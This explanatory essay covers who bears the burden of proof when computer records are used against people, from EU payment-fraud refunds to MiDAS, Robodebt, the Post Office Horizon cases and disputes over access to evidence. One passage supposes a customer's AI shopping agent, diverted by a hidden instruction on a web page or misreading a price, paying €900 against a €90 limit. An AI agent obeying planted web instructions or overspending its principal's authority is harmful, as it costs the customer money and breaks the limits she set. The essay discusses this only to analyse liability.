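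Before the bank concludes that the customer consented, lied or was grossly negligent, it must ask for her account and consider it. Her failure to answer cannot by itself justify any of these conclusions. Nor may the bank expect evidence that she couldn't reasonably have, such as recordings of phone calls. Silence therefore affects the customer and the bank differently, which makes sense because a customer often has no evidence to submit, whether or not she is telling the truth.

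The Regulation also requires the bank to prove that it did not let a payment through despite having objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud. If it did, the customer bears no loss unless she committed fraud herself. But an unusual payment is not in itself a sufficient reason for suspicion, so a €900 purchase from an unfamiliar shop would not be enough on its own.

Customers will be worse off on the timing of refunds than they are after the October ruling. Article 56 lets a bank withhold the money while it investigates a suspicion of gross negligence, provided that it has objectively justified reasons and gives them to the customer in writing. It then has 15 business days from the customer's report to pay or explain its refusal. The Polish seller, who is entitled to her €700 the next business day under the current rules, could wait three weeks under the new ones and then be refused,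 and she would again be the one who has to complain.

### What counts as gross negligence

Under the recitals to the Regulation, gross negligence requires "a significant degree of carelessness", such as keeping payment credentials next to the card in a form that others can easily find. An American customer who writes the PIN on a debit card does much the same thing but owes nothing extra for it.

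The recitals also list circumstances to consider, such as how new and complex the fraud was, whether the bank gave clear and specific warnings, and whether the customer ignored a direct intervention. Much of this evidence is in the bank's files. An adjudicator given only "customer entered her code on a fake site" also needs the text and timing of any warning before it can call her grossly negligent.

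The recitals acknowledge that countries interpret the term very differently, and the Regulation encourages the European Banking Authority to issue guidelines. An AI adjudicator trained on decisions from across the EU could easily hold a customer in one country to the stricter standard of another.

### Payments the customer was tricked into making

So far this section has mostly covered payments the customer didn't order. If a caller persuades her to send €900 herself, she has authorised the payment in the ordinary sense, and PSD2 gives her no general right to a refund.

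Article 59 of the new Regulation gives customers a right to a refund for one type of fraud. If someone poses as the customer's own bank, using a channel attributed to the bank (such as its phone number, email address or a copy of its website), the bank must refund the full amount. The customer must notify the bank without undue delay after discovering the fraud, and report it to the police. Once the bank has the notice and the police report, it has 15 business days to pay the refund or explain its refusal. It can refuse only for the customer's fraud or gross negligence, and it must prove whichever it alleges.

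However, the article doesn't expressly assign the burden of proving that the caller used the bank's number. The customer will presumably have to provide at least some initial evidence, and her phone's call list should be enough. An adjudicator that demands a recording would be asking for evidence the article treats as unavailable to her.

Article 59 does not cover fraud by someone posing as a relative, a courier or a police officer. The Regulation's drafters thought refunding every fraud would be disproportionate and expensive, and feared it might make customers less vigilant.

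The UK went further after *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), in which its Supreme Court held that a bank has no general duty to stop a payment its customer has clearly ordered. The customer in that case had sent £700,000 abroad on fraudsters' instructions. Since 7 October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator has required banks to reimburse consumers who were tricked into making domestic bank transfers, whoever the fraudster pretended to be. The bank normally has five business days to pay up to £85,000 per claim, and may deduct up to £100. It can refuse to pay if it proves that the customer was grossly negligent, unless vulnerability left the customer less able to protect themselves.

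The bank that received the money pays half of the refund, which gives it a reason to check its records. The customer's bank knows what warnings she saw, while the receiving bank knows who opened the fraudster's account and how quickly the money left it. Article 59 puts the whole refund on the customer's bank, so the receiving bank has less reason to check.

The Payment Systems Regulator reported that banks returned 86% of the money lost in cases the scheme covered in its first three months. This high rate suggests that banks seldom proved gross negligence. It doesn't measure how many refunds went to the right people, because it includes any refunds on false claims that banks failed to disprove.

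### The €900 payment, fact by fact

An AI adjudicator deciding the €900 dispute under PSD2 has to consider each disputed fact separately, because a missing record should affect only the fact it would have helped to prove.

| Disputed fact | Who must prove it | Records that would help | Result if there is no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment passed the required check without a technical fault | The bank | Authentication log and system records | Refund |
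| The customer consented | The bank, on the better reading of PSD2 and expressly under the new Regulation | Device history, location, delivery address | Refund |
| She delayed her report through gross negligence | The bank | When she opened the statement or an alert | Treat the report as timely |
| She was grossly negligent with her card or codes | The bank | Warnings sent to her, her own account of events | The bank bears the loss |
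| She is making a false claim | The bank | Earlier undisputed purchases on the same device | No finding of fraud |

Suppose the bank files only the log showing that the right code came from the newly enrolled phone. The log proves that the bank checked the code, but not that the customer consented to the payment, so the bank hasn't met its burden and she gets a refund. If a thief used stolen card details, the bank may be able to deduct up to €50, leaving her at least €850. It can't deduct anything if she couldn't have noticed the theft before the payment, or if the bank failed to require strong customer authentication (unless she committed fraud).

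The new Regulation will give the adjudicator more evidence to ask for. When someone activates a banking app remotely, the bank will have to alert the customer through different channels and, by default, wait four hours before the app works. A record of the alert would help the bank if the alert went to an email address the customer has used for years, but would help the customer if it went to a phone number that someone had changed that morning.

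Mistaking a successful login for proof of consent is easy, partly because "authorisation" in the card industry also means the bank's own approval of a payment. A file can therefore contain the word "authorised" even though nobody has asked whether the customer agreed, and a language model may copy that word into its findings.

A successful login can be weak evidence that the customer authorised a payment. If the bank's system blocks payments that fail the check, nearly every theft that reaches an adjudicator comes with a successful login. Suppose the log shows the right code for all payments that customers made themselves and for 98% of thefts. Starting from even odds, that log raises the probability that the customer authorised the payment to 1 / (1 + 0.98), or 50.5%. If the log instead shows her fingerprint on the phone she has used for three years, and such a log appears in 80% of genuine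 payments and 5% of thefts, the probability rises to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05), or about 94%, though both files could be labelled "authentication successful".

If she approved the payment because a caller posed as her bank, the login and the approval are both genuine. She would probably lose under PSD2 but recover the full €900 under the new Regulation unless the bank proved fraud or gross negligence on her part. The adjudicator therefore has to ask her what happened before the payment. A form that offers only "I made this payment" and "I did not" would prevent this.

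More of these disputes may go to bodies outside the courts. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, Parliament's negotiators insisted that every payment provider take part in alternative dispute resolution if the consumer chooses it.

### Careless customers, false claims and the cost to shops

Banks reasonably object that customers will take less care if somebody else pays for their mistakes, but customers still bear a large part of the losses. Payment users bore €84 million (about 75%) of the €112.7 million in fraud losses that providers in Ireland recorded for 2025, according to Central Bank of Ireland figures reported in EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026). The figures don't separate careless customers from those who could not have prevented the loss.

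The British scheme offers a rough test of whether protected customers become less careful. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counted 8% fewer cases of customers tricked into a transfer in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, although the amount lost rose by 12%. If customers had generally become less careful, the number of cases should have risen. But the scheme also gave banks a stronger reason to block suspicious transfers, which may have hidden some increase in carelessness.

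False claims by real cardholders are harder to measure. Many estimates come from companies that sell software for fighting disputes, and these estimates can include forgotten subscriptions and children's purchases as well as lies. An adjudicator shouldn't use them to set its initial odds that a claim is false.

A bank or shop can often answer these claims with records it already has. Since 2023, a rule of the card network Visa has let shops defeat certain fraud disputes by producing two earlier payments on the same card, at least 120 days old, that the customer never disputed. Details such as the device or internet address must match the disputed payment. The rule specifies the evidence, so nobody has to judge whether the customer seems honest. But a thief in the same household, or one who has taken over the customer's shopping account, may match those details too.

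A customer who makes a false claim also takes a risk, since the new Regulation requires a bank to tell the national authority if it concludes that she committed fraud. Because of that duty, an AI adjudicator should distinguish between finding that the bank has proved consent and finding that the customer lied. She may have forgotten the purchase, and the adjudicator can refuse her claim without accusing her of lying.

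Shops have a stronger complaint, because under card network rules the customer's bank can often recover a refund from them through a chargeback, particularly if the payment was made without strong authentication. The shop may lose both the goods and the money without seeing the bank's log. A shop with a 5% profit margin needs €18,000 in further sales to make up for a €900 loss.

A partial remedy is to make whoever chooses to skip the check bear the loss. Under the new Regulation, a shop's payment provider that uses an exemption from strong authentication must compensate the customer's bank for the resulting loss. That gives shops a reason to accept a slower checkout for expensive goods. The rule doesn't help a shop that did everything asked of it. In that case, the better remedy is to make the bank send its log before anyone charges the shop. Leaving the loss with the customer would only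 shift it to someone who knows even less about the check.

### Payments by the customer's own AI agent

Suppose instead that the customer had asked an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for her online, to buy running shoes for up to €90. She had connected it to her card and approved the connection with her fingerprint. The agent then made the €900 payment to a shop she had never heard of. The authentication is genuine, and the dispute is about what she allowed the agent to do.

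If a hidden instruction on a web page diverted the agent, Article 49 of the new Regulation may help the customer, because a payment is not authorised if a third party initiated or changed it without her consent. If the agent merely misread the price, no third party was involved. She can still argue that she consented only to €90, but the bank can reply that she chose the agent and accepted its mistakes.

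American law is less favourable to her. The Federal Reserve's *Electronic Fund Transfer Act* does not count a transfer as unauthorised if the customer furnished her card or code to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank that this person may no longer use it. That rule fits the case of a relative who borrows a card and buys too much. If a court applies the same rule to an AI agent or the company behind the agent, the customer bears the €900 loss. US regulators take the view that a customer has not "furnished" access to a thief who obtains it by fraud. This protects her if a hijacker makes the transfer, but not if the agent makes a mistake.

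A bank can try to settle the matter in advance with a contract term that treats everything a connected agent does as the customer's own act. Under the recitals to the EU Regulation, terms that increase the consumer's burden of proof should be void. But this term changes what counts as consent and doesn't mention proof, and the Regulation lets the bank and the customer agree on how she gives consent. It is unclear whether courts would see the term as a disguised shift of the burden. An AI adjudicator that simply applied it would refuse the refund without looking at the customer's instruction.

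The evidence is also held by different parties. The bank's log shows the login and the shop's shows the order, but the agent's developer holds the record of what the customer asked for, which pages the agent read and why it chose that shop. The customer may have a copy of the conversation, which is enough to show the €90 limit but not what went wrong. The bank never had the agent's log, so its failure to file that log isn't evidence for either side. The developer isn't a party to the dispute and loses nothing by not producing the log.

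Under EU law, a developer that operates as a payment initiation service, a licensed business that starts payments from customers' bank accounts, would have to prove authorisation within its own part of the process and could not change the amount or the payee. An agent that types a saved card number into a shop's checkout page probably would not count as such a service. The customer could ask the agent's developer for her personal data under EU privacy law, but the developer has a month to answer, and the bank may issue its refusal after 15 business days.

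A signed record made before the purchase would avoid much of this. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, introduced in 2025, the customer signs a digital mandate stating what the agent may buy, and others in the payment chain can check it. If the agent paid €900 under a mandate with a €90 limit, the mandate would contradict the bank's claim that the customer consented.

Where no such record exists, the bank is still better placed than the customer to obtain the evidence. It can refuse to let an agent connect to its accounts unless it gets access to the agent's logs. The customer usually doesn't learn that she needs the log until the money has gone.

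## What happens when a computer's output is taken as proof?

Under European payment law, a log showing that the right code was entered doesn't necessarily prove that the customer consented. By contrast, two benefit agencies and the British Post Office treated figures from their own computers as proof that someone had lied, owed money or stolen. They left that person to disprove it, usually with records that somebody else held.

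### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to decide who qualified for unemployment benefits. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the system also decided who had committed fraud, and Bridge Michigan reports that its design left out human oversight.

Much of the trouble came from how the agency estimated weekly wages. Benefits depend on what a person earns each week, but the agency often had only quarterly totals, which it spread evenly across the weeks. Suppose a cook earns $6,500 in the first ten weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and draws $350 a week in benefits for the last three. Dividing $6,500 by 13 weeks gives $500 a week, so she appears to have hidden $1,500 of wages during the three weeks when she earned nothing. She has to repay the $1,050 in benefits, and Michigan's fraud penalty at the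 time could add four times as much, for a total of $5,250.

A week-by-week breakdown of her pay would clear her, but her former employer had it. The agency itself later struggled to get these breakdowns from employers, and a claimant had less leverage and often didn't know she needed one. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeal over the system, claimants said it sent a questionnaire to an online account that many people no longer checked, allowed ten days for a reply, and treated a failure to reply as fraud. Failing to reply is almost no evidence of fraud if the person never saw the questionnaire.

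State auditors also criticised the notices. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that they found people could not appeal in time because the agency had not notified them properly. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the auditors also wanted the agency to explain better why it was accusing people.

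Published error rates for MiDAS range from 47.5% to 93% because they cover different groups of cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that 53,633 cases were flagged as fraud, and that a state review of some of them found 93% of those reviewed to be wrong. The Associated Press (2017) reported that this rate applies to cases the computer system decided. The 47.5% comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment insurance agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency was reviewing another 28,000 cases, in which staff had apparently played some part, and had overturned 6,872 of the first 14,454. Another rate, 92%, comes from appeals, which people with a good defence are more likely to file.

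The 47.5% reversal rate partly reflects a default the agency changed before it began counting. In 72% of the overturned cases, it had averaged wages over a quarter, a method the U.S. Department of Labor had since disallowed. In 2014 the agency had treated a missing weekly wage breakdown as fraud, but in 2017 it dropped the accusation unless the employer supplied one. It therefore cleared about 4,950 people for lack of proof, without any new evidence, and some of them may have worked while drawing benefits. The other reversals come to about 13% of the cases reviewed.

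The agency stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and the state agreed to wider reforms in 2017. By Bridge Michigan's count, the system had flagged 40,000 people whose claims were valid. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could sue the state for damages if it had taken their money without due process. The state settled for $20 million that autumn.

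### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency made the same mistake on a larger scale with a debt-recovery scheme, popularly called Robodebt, that ran from 2015 to November 2019. The scheme compared the income people had reported while on benefits with annual figures from the tax office. Australian benefits depend on income in each fortnight, so the scheme divided the annual figure by 26.

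Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then has no work and claims a benefit for the other half. The scheme averages her A$13,000 income over the whole year, which gives A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the scheme calculates that she was overpaid A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. It bills her A$2,600, although she reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

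Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but compliance officers checked each mismatch and could use the agency's legal power to demand payslips from employers. Robodebt passed that work to the person on benefits. The agency sent her a letter asking her to explain the difference online, sometimes for a job she had left five years earlier. If she didn't answer, or couldn't get her payslips because the café she had worked for had closed, the agency calculated her debt from the averaged figure. The change let the agency increase its checks from roughly 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

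In March 2017 Terry Carney, who heard welfare appeals at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that an averaged income did not prove a debt, and that the agency had to prove that the debt existed. The government never appealed, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so his reasoning helped only the people whose cases he heard.

Deanna Amato then took the question to the Federal Court. The agency had claimed about A$2,750 from her and taken her tax refund. After she sued, it obtained her actual pay records and recalculated the debt as A$1.48. In November 2019 the government conceded the case, and the court declared her debt invalid because the agency had no evidence that could show she owed it.

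In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), the Federal Court approved a class settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money, paid A$112 million in the settlement, and in September 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "crude and cruel" in its 2023 report. It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging probably conflicted with the law.

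Nobody has measured how many Robodebt debts were wrong. The government acknowledged in early 2017 that about one in five people who received a first letter owed nothing after explaining the discrepancy in their income records. That figure leaves out everyone who paid because they couldn't find their payslips. After Amato's case, the error rate mattered little legally, because a debt based only on income averaging was invalid even if the amount was right.

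### The Post Office's Horizon system

Fujitsu built Horizon, the accounting system that the British Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. The subpostmasters who ran most branches entered every sale and payment, and Horizon computed how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the branch had less, Horizon showed a shortfall. A shortfall can come from theft, a mistake at the counter or a software fault, and the figure doesn't show which.

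Subpostmasters' contracts made them liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, but the Post Office demanded the whole of any shortfall. It also prosecuted many subpostmasters itself for theft, fraud or false accounting. To defend herself, a subpostmaster needed evidence that the software had failed, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error records and full transaction data.

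Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Yorkshire, had no lawyer when he disputed a shortfall of about £26,000 in a civil court. In 2007 the judge held that he had to show that the accounts he had signed were wrong. He couldn't, and an order to pay about £321,000 of the Post Office's legal costs bankrupted him. Seema Misra had an expert, who asked for much more Horizon data than the Post Office disclosed. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant.

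In *Bates v Post Office*, a group action by about 550 subpostmasters, the High Court found in December 2019 that Horizon's faults could create shortfalls and had done so. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021). It held that the Post Office "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by treating a shortfall on the screen as a real loss, while withholding the material defendants needed to show otherwise.

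More than 900 subpostmasters were reportedly convicted between 1999 and 2015 (Mayer Brown, 2025). Many others repaid shortfalls without being prosecuted, and the public inquiry's first volume (July 2025) put the number of people eligible for compensation at about 10,000. As with Robodebt, no error rate exists. Parliament quashed most of the convictions together by statute in 2024, without deciding which defendants had taken money, because reviewing each case would have taken years.

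That statute doesn't cover prosecutions by the benefits department. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) puts these at about 100 and reports that the department is reviewing them slowly. The statute also doesn't cover cases involving Capture, an earlier Post Office accounting program that ran from floppy disks. Lord Beamish, who exposed the Capture cases, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that there were probably fewer than 30 and that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

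### The presumption that a computer was working

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Until Parliament repealed it in 1999, section 69 of a 1984 statute required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the machine had worked properly. According to Mayer Brown, Parliament had dropped the equivalent rule for civil cases in 1995 without replacing it with a presumption.

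In principle, the presumption can be rebutted with fairly little evidence. The Expert Witness Institute explains that a defendant has only to show that the software may have malfunctioned, after which the side relying on the record must prove that it worked. But as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out, someone without access to the system is unlikely to be able to get the evidence needed to show this.

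People disagree about how much the presumption contributed to the Horizon convictions. The Post Office Scandal website's author, who has followed the affair closely, knows of no case against a subpostmaster in which anyone quoted the presumption. According to DIGIT, the government says the convictions came from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and that a different presumption could not stop a party from misleading the court.

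The Capture cases give the government some support. The Post Office used Capture in the 1990s, when section 69 still required proof that the computer had worked, and courts convicted people anyway. Section 69 was a weak safeguard in practice. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills were working, because she was familiar with them. A Post Office employee could probably have given similar evidence about Horizon.

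Even so, a rule can shape a trial without anyone citing it. If the court starts by assuming the shortfall is real, the prosecution can prove its case with a printout, and nobody has to explain how the software computed the figure. The defendant then has to ask for the error records, and a judge who assumes the system works has little reason to order a long and expensive search for faults. That assumption made it easier to get away with the non-disclosure that the government blames.

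### Why not simply abolish it?

Most computer records are routine, accurate and undisputed. A prosecution may use phone messages, door-entry times and a hundred till receipts, and calling an engineer to vouch for each device would waste time. The UK government warned that having to prove that every device works could slow cases down, and gave sexual offences as an example of cases that often depend on digital evidence. Wealthy defendants could also demand such proof just to cause delay. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, answered an earlier version of this argument by asking how such pervasive evidence could remain above the law (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*).

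Her answer is stronger for some records than for others. Suppose 12,000 branches each file 50 accounts a year, or 600,000 in all. One account in 10,000 shows a false shortfall because of a software fault, and one in 10,000 shows a real one because of theft. The software is right 99.99% of the time, but investigators look only at the 120 accounts with shortfalls, and software faults caused half of those. A system's general accuracy is therefore a good reason to trust a record picked at random, but a poor reason to trust one picked because it looked wrong.

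Reformers have therefore looked for a middle rule. One option is to change the rule only for evidence that software generates, such as a computed shortfall, and not for what a device merely captures, such as a text message. The Ministry of Justice favoured this option in its call for evidence. The distinction is sensible, but phones that automatically edit the photographs they take already blur it.

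An amendment proposed in the House of Lords, whose text appears in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have removed the presumption that computers work correctly. It would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Unchallenged routine records would have been admitted without proof of reliability. A subpostmaster who disputed a shortfall could have made the prosecution show that Horizon was reliable.

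The amendment would have done less for the many subpostmasters who pleaded guilty to false accounting, often to avoid a charge of theft. They couldn't judge whether a challenge was worth making, because the Post Office told them that nobody else had problems with Horizon. *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence*, a 2021 proposal by the barrister Paul Marshall and colleagues, deals with this better by first requiring whoever relies on the system to disclose its known errors, record of changes and audits. That party would have to prove that the system had worked only if those documents raised doubts. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors for Horizon, so the disclosure would have cost little. Any such rule also needs judges and lawyers who can understand the documents, and the research project Probable Futures warns that training them can be expensive.

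### Where reform stands in late 2026

The Ministry of Justice called for evidence on the presumption between January and April 2025, and its page still lists the call only as closed. In early 2026, members of the House of Lords tried to change the law by amending the Victims and Courts Bill. Their first amendment, set out in UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill*, would have reinstated section 69. The redrafted version, with three routes to admission, was debated on 10 March.

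Speakers from several parties supported the amendment. Lord Keen, for the Conservatives, said the need to remove the presumption was now clear and asked what had become of the call for evidence, according to Parallel Parliament. Lord Arbuthnot quoted a letter in which the minister herself described stricter rules abroad, with France requiring proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered and Germany requiring systems to meet formal test protocols. He said criminal justice in those countries had not ground to a halt. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on the understanding that changes to court rules and guidance for prosecutors would follow.

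The court rules have not changed yet. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes them, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every case that a computer worked, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). It approved a narrower draft, meant to encourage compliance with existing conditions for admitting hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer, and sent it to ministers to discuss with the members of the House of Lords who had spoken in the debate. But the committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, does not change the part on hearsay, for which the draft was proposed. The presumption is therefore still in force, and even the draft would not have removed it.

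### The burden, the calculation or the missing check

The failures differed, but all three accusers treated a discrepancy between two figures as wrongdoing. They collected the money, or prosecuted, before anyone independent had looked at the underlying records.

| | MiDAS | Robodebt | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Often spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks | Spread a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights | Usually correct, but software faults created some shortfalls |
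| Who held the missing record | Former employers | Former employers, from whom the agency could demand payslips | The Post Office and Fujitsu |
| If the accused could show nothing | A finding of fraud | A debt | Repayment, and sometimes conviction |
| Human check | None in the fully automatic cases | Mostly removed | Investigators, lawyers, judges and juries, who relied on the same figures |

MiDAS and Robodebt averaged people's income correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from the averages, an error that anyone who had held an irregular job could have predicted. Weekly or fortnightly pay data would have fixed the calculation. Putting the burden of proof on the agency would also have worked, because an average is almost no evidence of what someone earned in a particular week, so the agency would have had to get the payslips. When Michigan reviewed its accusations by this standard, it dropped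 thousands of them.

Human review prevents fewer errors than people tend to assume. In Michigan, the agency overturned 47.5% of the cases that staff had apparently handled in part, compared with 93% of the fully automatic ones, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. An official who works from the same averaged wage figures and applies the same rule as the computer will make the same mistake.

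Every defendant in the Horizon cases had a human prosecutor and a human judge, and in the criminal cases the prosecution already had the burden of proof, at the law's highest standard. None of this helped, because the courts accepted Horizon's figure as evidence of a loss and the defence couldn't get the records that would have cast doubt on it. Assigning the burden to the record holder therefore isn't enough if a deployer's AI adjudicator accepts the record holder's own computed conclusion as meeting it.

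### Needing evidence to get evidence

In the March debate Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines that problem in mostly American lawsuits over AI and other automated systems. Claimants must usually show why they need access, and the private party that controls the evidence can demand a justification that only that evidence could supply. Cen, Ismael and Zheng call this the "privatization of proof".

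Several of their cases involve people in a position like the bank customer's. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday over screening tools that he says rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. When he asked for data on whether one of the tools was biased, Workday replied that no evaluation data existed because the tool was an algorithm and not a model, although its own fact sheet mentioned statistical tests for bias. The court accepted the reply. Workday also said that data on other applicants belonged to the employers who used its tools, and the employers sent Mobley's lawyers back to Workday.

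Two Canadian cases are closer to the work of an AI adjudicator. Canadian immigration officers use a spreadsheet tool called Chinook, which summarises applications and offers ready-made reasons for refusal. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), the court did not order disclosure, partly because it accepted that Chinook only organises information. The spreadsheets no longer existed anyway, because the department deleted them daily.

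In *Jahanian v. Canada* (2024), lawyers argued that the ready-made reasons hide what officers are really deciding. An officer who doubts an applicant's honesty must contact her and let her respond, but one who finds the evidence insufficient can refuse without doing so. If the tool offers wording about insufficient evidence, an officer may use it in both cases, and an applicant whose honesty was doubted loses her chance to respond. The court did not rule on this argument because the lawyers raised it too late. But a customer would lose the same chance if an AI adjudicator wrote "the customer has not provided sufficient evidence" when it had actually rejected her claim as dishonest.

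### Twenty-four disputes over TrueAllele

TrueAllele is a program that analyses mixed DNA samples, such as one taken from a gun that several people have handled. It computes how many times more probable the sample is if the suspect contributed to it than if an unrelated person did. Prosecutors use the result in court, while the company that sells the program keeps its source code secret.

Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the two sides fought over access to that code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. The legal test for scientific evidence seems to have made little difference. Some American courts consider mainly whether scientists generally accept a method, while others follow the *Daubert* decision and also consider whether anyone can test the method and how often it errs. The *Daubert* test ought to favour access, yet courts refused access in three of the four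 disputes under that test. Four cases are too few to settle the point. The survey doesn't show how often TrueAllele is wrong, and so many refusals make that harder to find out.

*People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015) is the leading case in which a court refused to give the defence the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program. The California appeals court reasoned that the defence could assess the program from patents, published articles and validation studies, and noted that the defence's own expert understood the method. Mark Perlin, who developed TrueAllele, had a financial interest in it, testified for the prosecution, and had produced much of the evidence that it worked.

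In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered access. It noted that Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies offered to support the program, and that the seventh acknowledged his involvement. The court considered it circular to use a developer's own studies to block an independent review that might contradict them.

Corey Pickett's lawyers, unlike Martell Chubbs's, could also point to a federal judge's earlier order to release the code of FST, a different program based on the same method. Reviewers found that FST left out certain parts of the DNA that carried little information, which its documentation didn't reveal. The omission turned out to make suspects look more likely to be guilty. Pickett could therefore show what a code review might find without having seen TrueAllele's code. The other two successful requests, also fairly recent, relied on similar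 arguments about comparable software. Defendants can argue this way only if another court has already ordered the release of a similar program's code.

A defendant may need the code itself, because a description of the method covers many possible programs and the fault may be in the one that produced the result. The court in Chubbs was reasonably concerned about cost and secrecy. Most reviews will probably find nothing important, and a company that must give its code to every defendant risks losing it to a competitor. But a protective order that restricts who may read the code removes most of the risk of theft.

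### Seven kinds of access and a three-part test

Cen and colleagues list seven advantages that the company behind a system usually has over the person challenging it. The examples here apply their list to a claimant whom an agency's AI system has flagged for fraud.

| Advantage | What it would let the claimant do |
|---|---|
| Model | Run her own file again with one detail changed |
| Data | See whether the training cases resembled hers |
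| Documentation | Learn which rules and thresholds the designers chose |
| Logs | See what the system received and produced in her case |
| Expertise | Know what to ask for, and dispute a technical answer |
| Computing power | Run enough tests to find a pattern |
| Infrastructure | Use the tools that make such tests practical |

One kind of access can often replace another. A company that won't release its training data might let an expert test the model, or supply a representative sample. The earlier scandals suggest that documentation, the easiest kind to provide, is sometimes enough. One sentence, "we divide annual income by 26", would have exposed Robodebt. But Horizon's faults depended on what had happened in a particular branch, so a subpostmaster needed logs. Only an examination of the code revealed the fault in FST.

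One proposed test for disputes over access to evidence has three steps. The judge first compares what each side has. The request fails if the claimant can already prove her case, or if she couldn't prove it even with everything the other side has.

The second step weighs the request against a baseline, which is the least access that would let her reproduce the basic facts of her claim. The judge should favour the request if

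(benefit of requested access) / (risk of requested access) ≥ (benefit of baseline access) / (risk of baseline access).

Benefit here means what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access on her own. Risk means the company's possible loss, weighted by how likely it is. Suppose that in a case like Misra's the baseline is a supervised rerun of the branch's transactions, with a benefit of £40,000 and a risk of £4,000, a ratio of 10. A request for the branch's error log, with a benefit of £60,000 and a risk of £2,000, has a ratio of 30 and passes. A request for the full source code, with a benefit of £200,000 and a risk of £100,000, has a ratio of 2 and fails.

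In the third step, the company can offer a substitute, such as a neutral expert or a secure test environment, if it serves the claimant's purpose equally well and its ratio is no worse. Trade secrecy counts as a risk in the second step and can shape the substitute in the third, but it can't block access altogether.

The test guarantees some access to a claimant who gets past the first step, since the baseline always passes, but it is less exact than the formula suggests. The benefit measures how expensive the access would be to replicate, and even access that is expensive to replicate may prove nothing. Cen and colleagues chose this measure because nobody can know in advance whether a document will prove the claim, and they rely on the third step to correct overestimates. The company also knows most about the risk and has a strong reason to exaggerate it. At the first step, the judge has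 to guess what the claimant could prove with the other side's records before anyone has opened them, and a judge as confident in Horizon as Misra's was might have refused access at that point.

In the third step, a company that values its secrets more than the case can also refuse access and let the court draw an adverse inference. This resembles EU product law, which presumes a defect when a manufacturer withholds evidence. The option is workable for an employer with a secret ranking system, which then loses one lawsuit. A prosecutor who refused access would have to let the jury assume that the software was wrong.

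## Which side do AI models favour when the evidence is thin?

Human judges and officials accepted Horizon's shortfalls and Robodebt's averages. An AI adjudicator could likewise defer to a company's records, or it could side with whoever complains. Several research groups have run experiments that bear on this, though hardly any set out to study burdens of proof.

### Consumers and merchants on Dianping

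*Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used disputes from Dianping, a Chinese review platform for restaurants, hotels and other local businesses. A consumer posts a bad review, the merchant replies, and volunteers vote on which of them is more reasonable. The volunteers can rarely check either side's claims, so they mostly judge from two opposing statements.

The researchers chose 100 disputes, half of which the volunteers had decided in the consumer's favour. They then changed one thing at a time in one party's statement but kept the core facts the same. For example, a merchant might mention the platform's rules, or a consumer might threaten to complain.

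Fifty people each judged 70 disputes on a five-point scale from strong support for the merchant to strong support for the consumer. Half worked alone, and half also saw advice labelled as AI output. On the unchanged disputes, people working alone leaned slightly towards the merchant, but this was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). The table shows the extra shift towards the merchant after each change. The effect size is the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

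| Change to one party's statement | People alone | People with "AI" advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions platform rules | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Threatens consequences | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Offers or asks for compensation | 0.38 | 0.36 |
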